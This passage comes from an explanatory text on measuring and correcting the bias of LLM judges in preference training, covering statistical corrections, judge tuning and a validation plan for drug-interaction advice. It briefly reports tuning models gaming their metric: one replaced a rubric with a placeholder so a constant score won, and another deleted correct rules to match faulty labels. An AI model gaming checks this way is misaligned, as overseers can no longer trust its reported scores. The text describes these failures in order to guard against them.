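If experts label all 186 disputed pairs, 107 errors remain among the pairs on which the judges agree, and the judges may be confident about all of them. The remedy is to spend part of the budget on a random sample of these agreed pairs. About 13% of them are mislabeled in this example, so 100 expert labels would uncover about 13 errors.

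### Measuring the judge's bias and subtracting it

A random sample also allows a developer to correct a judge's overall result. Suppose a trained model and its starting model answer the same 10,000 health questions, and the judge prefers the trained model's answer on 62% of them. Experts then judge a random 300 of the pairs. On those 300, the judge's win rate for the trained model is 63% and the experts' is 51%. The judge therefore overrates the trained model by 12 points, and the corrected estimate is

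$$62\% - (63\% - 51\%) = 50\%$$

This method is called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is 50% rather than 51% because the judge's results suggest that the 300 pairs were slightly more favourable to the trained model than the full set.

The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 72 of the 300, with the judge favouring the trained model on 54 and the experts favouring it on 18. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two verdicts (0.475 here) and $s_J$ is that of the judge's verdicts (0.485), the standard error is approximately

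$$\sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{300} + \frac{s_J^2}{10{,}000}} = 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is about 45% to 55%. The improvement suggested by the judge's labels has disappeared, and the trained model could be slightly better or slightly worse than before.

The experts' 300 labels alone would have given 51%, plus or minus 5.7 points, so the 10,000 judge labels hardly narrowed the range. A developer can do better by giving the judge less weight. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe the general form, in which a factor $\lambda$ multiplies the difference between the judge's results on the full set and on the sample:

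$$\text{estimate} = 51\% + \lambda\,(62\% - 63\%)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original correction, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best $\lambda$ in this example is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 50.4%, plus or minus 4.8 points. It would take about 410 expert labels alone to be as precise, so the 10,000 judge labels add as much precision as roughly 110 more expert labels.

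Correcting the average doesn't correct the individual labels. If the sample is typical, about 2,400 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, 1,800 in favour of the trained model and 600 against it, and nobody knows which ones. The developer could bring the win rate down to 50% by reversing 1,200 randomly chosen labels that favour the trained model, but this would correct about 340 labels and make about 860 correct ones wrong. Subtracting 12 points from every score would have no effect, because the constant cancels out within each pair.

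A separate correction for each topic is more useful, but it needs more labels. With 300 labels spread over ten topics, each correction uses 30 pairs and has a margin of error of about 17 points.

### Correcting the loss during training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the training loss. Liu, Shi and Sun cite this work in their review as an example of combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. The method, debiased DPO, first calculates the ordinary DPO loss $\ell$ on $N$ pairs labelled by the judge. It then uses $n$ pairs with both a judge's label $\hat{z}$ and a human label $z$ to estimate how much of that loss comes from the judge's bias, and subtracts it:

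$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge pairs}} \ell(\hat{z}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat{z}) - \ell(z)\big]$$

When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero and the pair doesn't affect the correction. When they disagree, the correction cancels a push towards the judge's choice and adds one towards the person's. If the two sets are the same sizes as those in the win-rate example, each human-labelled pair has about 33 times the weight of a judge-labelled pair, whereas simple mixing would give them equal weight. Xia and colleagues write that simple mixing doesn't generally remove the judge's bias and may reinforce it.

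The factor $w$ corrects for expert-labelled answers that came from a different model than the judge-labelled ones. It compares how likely each model was to write the two answers in an expert-labelled pair. If the model that wrote the judge-labelled answers was three times as likely to write each answer, the pair counts nine times. A few unusual pairs can therefore dominate the correction, so it's safer for experts to label answers from the same model as the judge-labelled ones.

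The correction still works on average, but the judge's wrong labels stay in the data. The policy has to generalise from the pairs where experts overruled the judge to similar pairs the experts never saw. If 1% of questions concern drug interactions, a random sample of 300 should contain about three, and there is a 5% chance it will contain none.

Xia and colleagues also propose a version that estimates preference probabilities directly, without the Bradley-Terry model. They tested both methods on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, none of which needed a specialist, and report results close to those of training entirely on human labels.

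Frankel and colleagues argue that removing all the bias can be a mistake when human labels are scarce. They show that, except in a special case, the random error of a fully corrected update has a floor set by the number of human labels, however many judge labels the developer adds. Their method applies only a fraction $a$ of the correction for bias. With a very large supply of judge labels, the best fraction is

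$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias, $n$ is the number of human labels and $S$ is the variance that remains in the human signal after allowing for what the judge predicts. In the win-rate example, $B$ is 0.12 and $S$ is about 0.18. With 300 expert labels the best fraction is 96%, but with ten it is only 45%, because ten labels are too few to measure the bias well.

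In practice nobody knows $B$, so the method estimates it during training from the same scarce labels. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier correction methods with reward models, DPO and GRPO. In their largest experiments, they trained a three-billion-parameter model on general preferences and school mathematics. The formula minimises average error. This may be the wrong goal in medicine, because a partly corrected bias could leave a rare but dangerous mistake in place.

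### Teaching the judge

Expert labels can also improve the judge. A developer can fine-tune the judge on them, put some in its prompt as worked examples, or rewrite its instructions until its verdicts match the labels. But the judge may then match those particular labels and do no better on anything else.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored the code quality of software directories from 1 to 5. Tuning its prompt on 15 directories brought exact agreement with the reference scores to 80% (12 of 15), but on the full suite of 54, the same prompt agreed on only 51.9% (28 of 54). If the full suite included the same 12 matches, the judge agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

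Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a language model scored the other 39 after Wahi's team had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. If engineers had scored those 39 too, the judge might have agreed with them more often than it did with the model.

The team revised the judge's instructions over four rounds, tightening the definitions, adding checks and capping the scores for known defects, but agreement on the 54 directories stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, no higher than at the start. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. That is a gain of five directories in a single run, so the test needs repeating.

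The judge sometimes misjudged what matters, which is hard to correct with a few examples. For example, one library contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge described its error handling as defensive and gave it 4 out of 5.

Automatic tuning can also bring scores closer to the experts' without improving the judge. In an early prototype, the tuning model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's output and recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was on average 0.92 from the human scores, while the judge's own scores had been 0.96 away, so the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

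Faulty labels also cause problems. In another of Wahi's projects, a software bug changed some reviewers' labels from contract violation to compliance. The tuning model then deleted correct tax rules from the prompt of the model under test to make that model's answers match the faulty labels.

A judge that agrees with experts on unseen answers may still be easy to exploit, as Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was, so an exposure audit is worthwhile even after tuning.

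### Labelling by type of question

A developer can also use different labelling methods for different types of question. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this at Tencent in *HRLAIF*, with ChatGPT as the judge. They collected nine answers to each of 18,500 questions in Chinese and English, then had people check 500 of the judge's labels in each main category.

| Category | Ordinary judging | Judging by task type |
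|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Other, including reasoning and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |

Ordinary judging was little better than guessing in three of the four categories. For mathematics and multiple choice, Li and colleagues gave the judge the known answer and had it check each response's final result. A correct response was always ranked above a wrong one. If both responses were correct, the judge compared their reasoning, and if both were wrong, the pair got no label. Labelling all nine responses to a question this way cost ¥0.35, compared with ¥6.3 for three people to label a single pair.

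About 20 reviewers then assessed the trained models on 240 new questions. They preferred the ordinary RLAIF model's answers to the starting model's in 58.1% of comparisons, but found only 58.3% of its answers satisfactory, compared with 62.9% of the starting model's. The RLAIF model had improved the style of answers that were already good but introduced more errors. The model trained with labelling by task type won 56.9% of comparisons, and reviewers found 65.0% of its answers satisfactory.

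The rise from 62.9% to 65.0% is only five questions out of 240, and the model also trained on 1,000 extra harmful prompts, so the labels weren't the only difference. Satisfaction on mathematics stayed at 25% for all three models even though the labels had become much more accurate, since better labels alone can't make a weak model good at mathematics.

The "hybrid" in HRLAIF refers to different ways of using an AI judge, not to a mixture of AI and expert labels. A developer with a budget for experts could extend the method by using reference answers where results are checkable and reserving experts for categories like the one in the last row of the table. Sorting questions by type can fail when a question belongs to two types. For example, a pharmacist's dose calculation has a checkable result, but an answer with the right number may still omit that the drug is unsafe for someone with kidney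 disease.

### Validating a judge of drug-interaction advice

Suppose a developer wants to use a judge to train a model that answers patients' questions about drug interactions. A validation could work as follows, with illustrative sample sizes.

1. Draw 400 questions at random from those that patients actually ask, and have the starting policy write two answers to each. Don't select them by the judge's confidence, because hard cases alone can't show how accurate it is overall. Add 100 pairs in which one answer is known to be dangerous, and report their results separately.

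2. Have two pharmacists judge every pair independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. Record how often they agree, since that is the expert baseline, then send disputed pairs to a third pharmacist. Check a few labels by hand after loading them into the software, in case a bug has reversed them.

3. Use 200 of the random pairs to tune the judge, and lock the other 200 away until tuning is finished. If the judge then agrees with the pharmacists on 80% of the locked pairs, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. Much smaller sets say little. Wahi reports one improvement of 10.5 points on a held-out set, but the set had 19 cases, so the improvement was two cases.

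4. Check the dangerous pairs. Even if the judge never prefers the dangerous answer in 100 pairs, its true error rate on such pairs could be as high as 3%. Set the acceptable error rates before looking at any of these results.

5. Collect new expert labels during training, because the policy's answers will drift away from the original sample. Every 100 steps, take 100 new questions at random and have two pharmacists compare the current policy's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. The judge compares the same pairs.

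6. Stop if the judge's win rate for the policy keeps rising while the pharmacists' falls, and return to the last checkpoint that the pharmacists preferred. One check of 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 9 points on the gap between judge and pharmacists, if they disagree as often as in the win-rate example. A gap that grows from zero to 20 points would stand out, but a drift of 5 points would only show up after several checks. If the developer uses these labels to retune the judge, the next test needs new ones.

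With five checks during training, the pharmacists make 2,000 judgements, not counting the third opinions. At $16 each, these judgements cost $32,000, while one expert label on each of ProMedical's 50,000 training pairs would cost $800,000.
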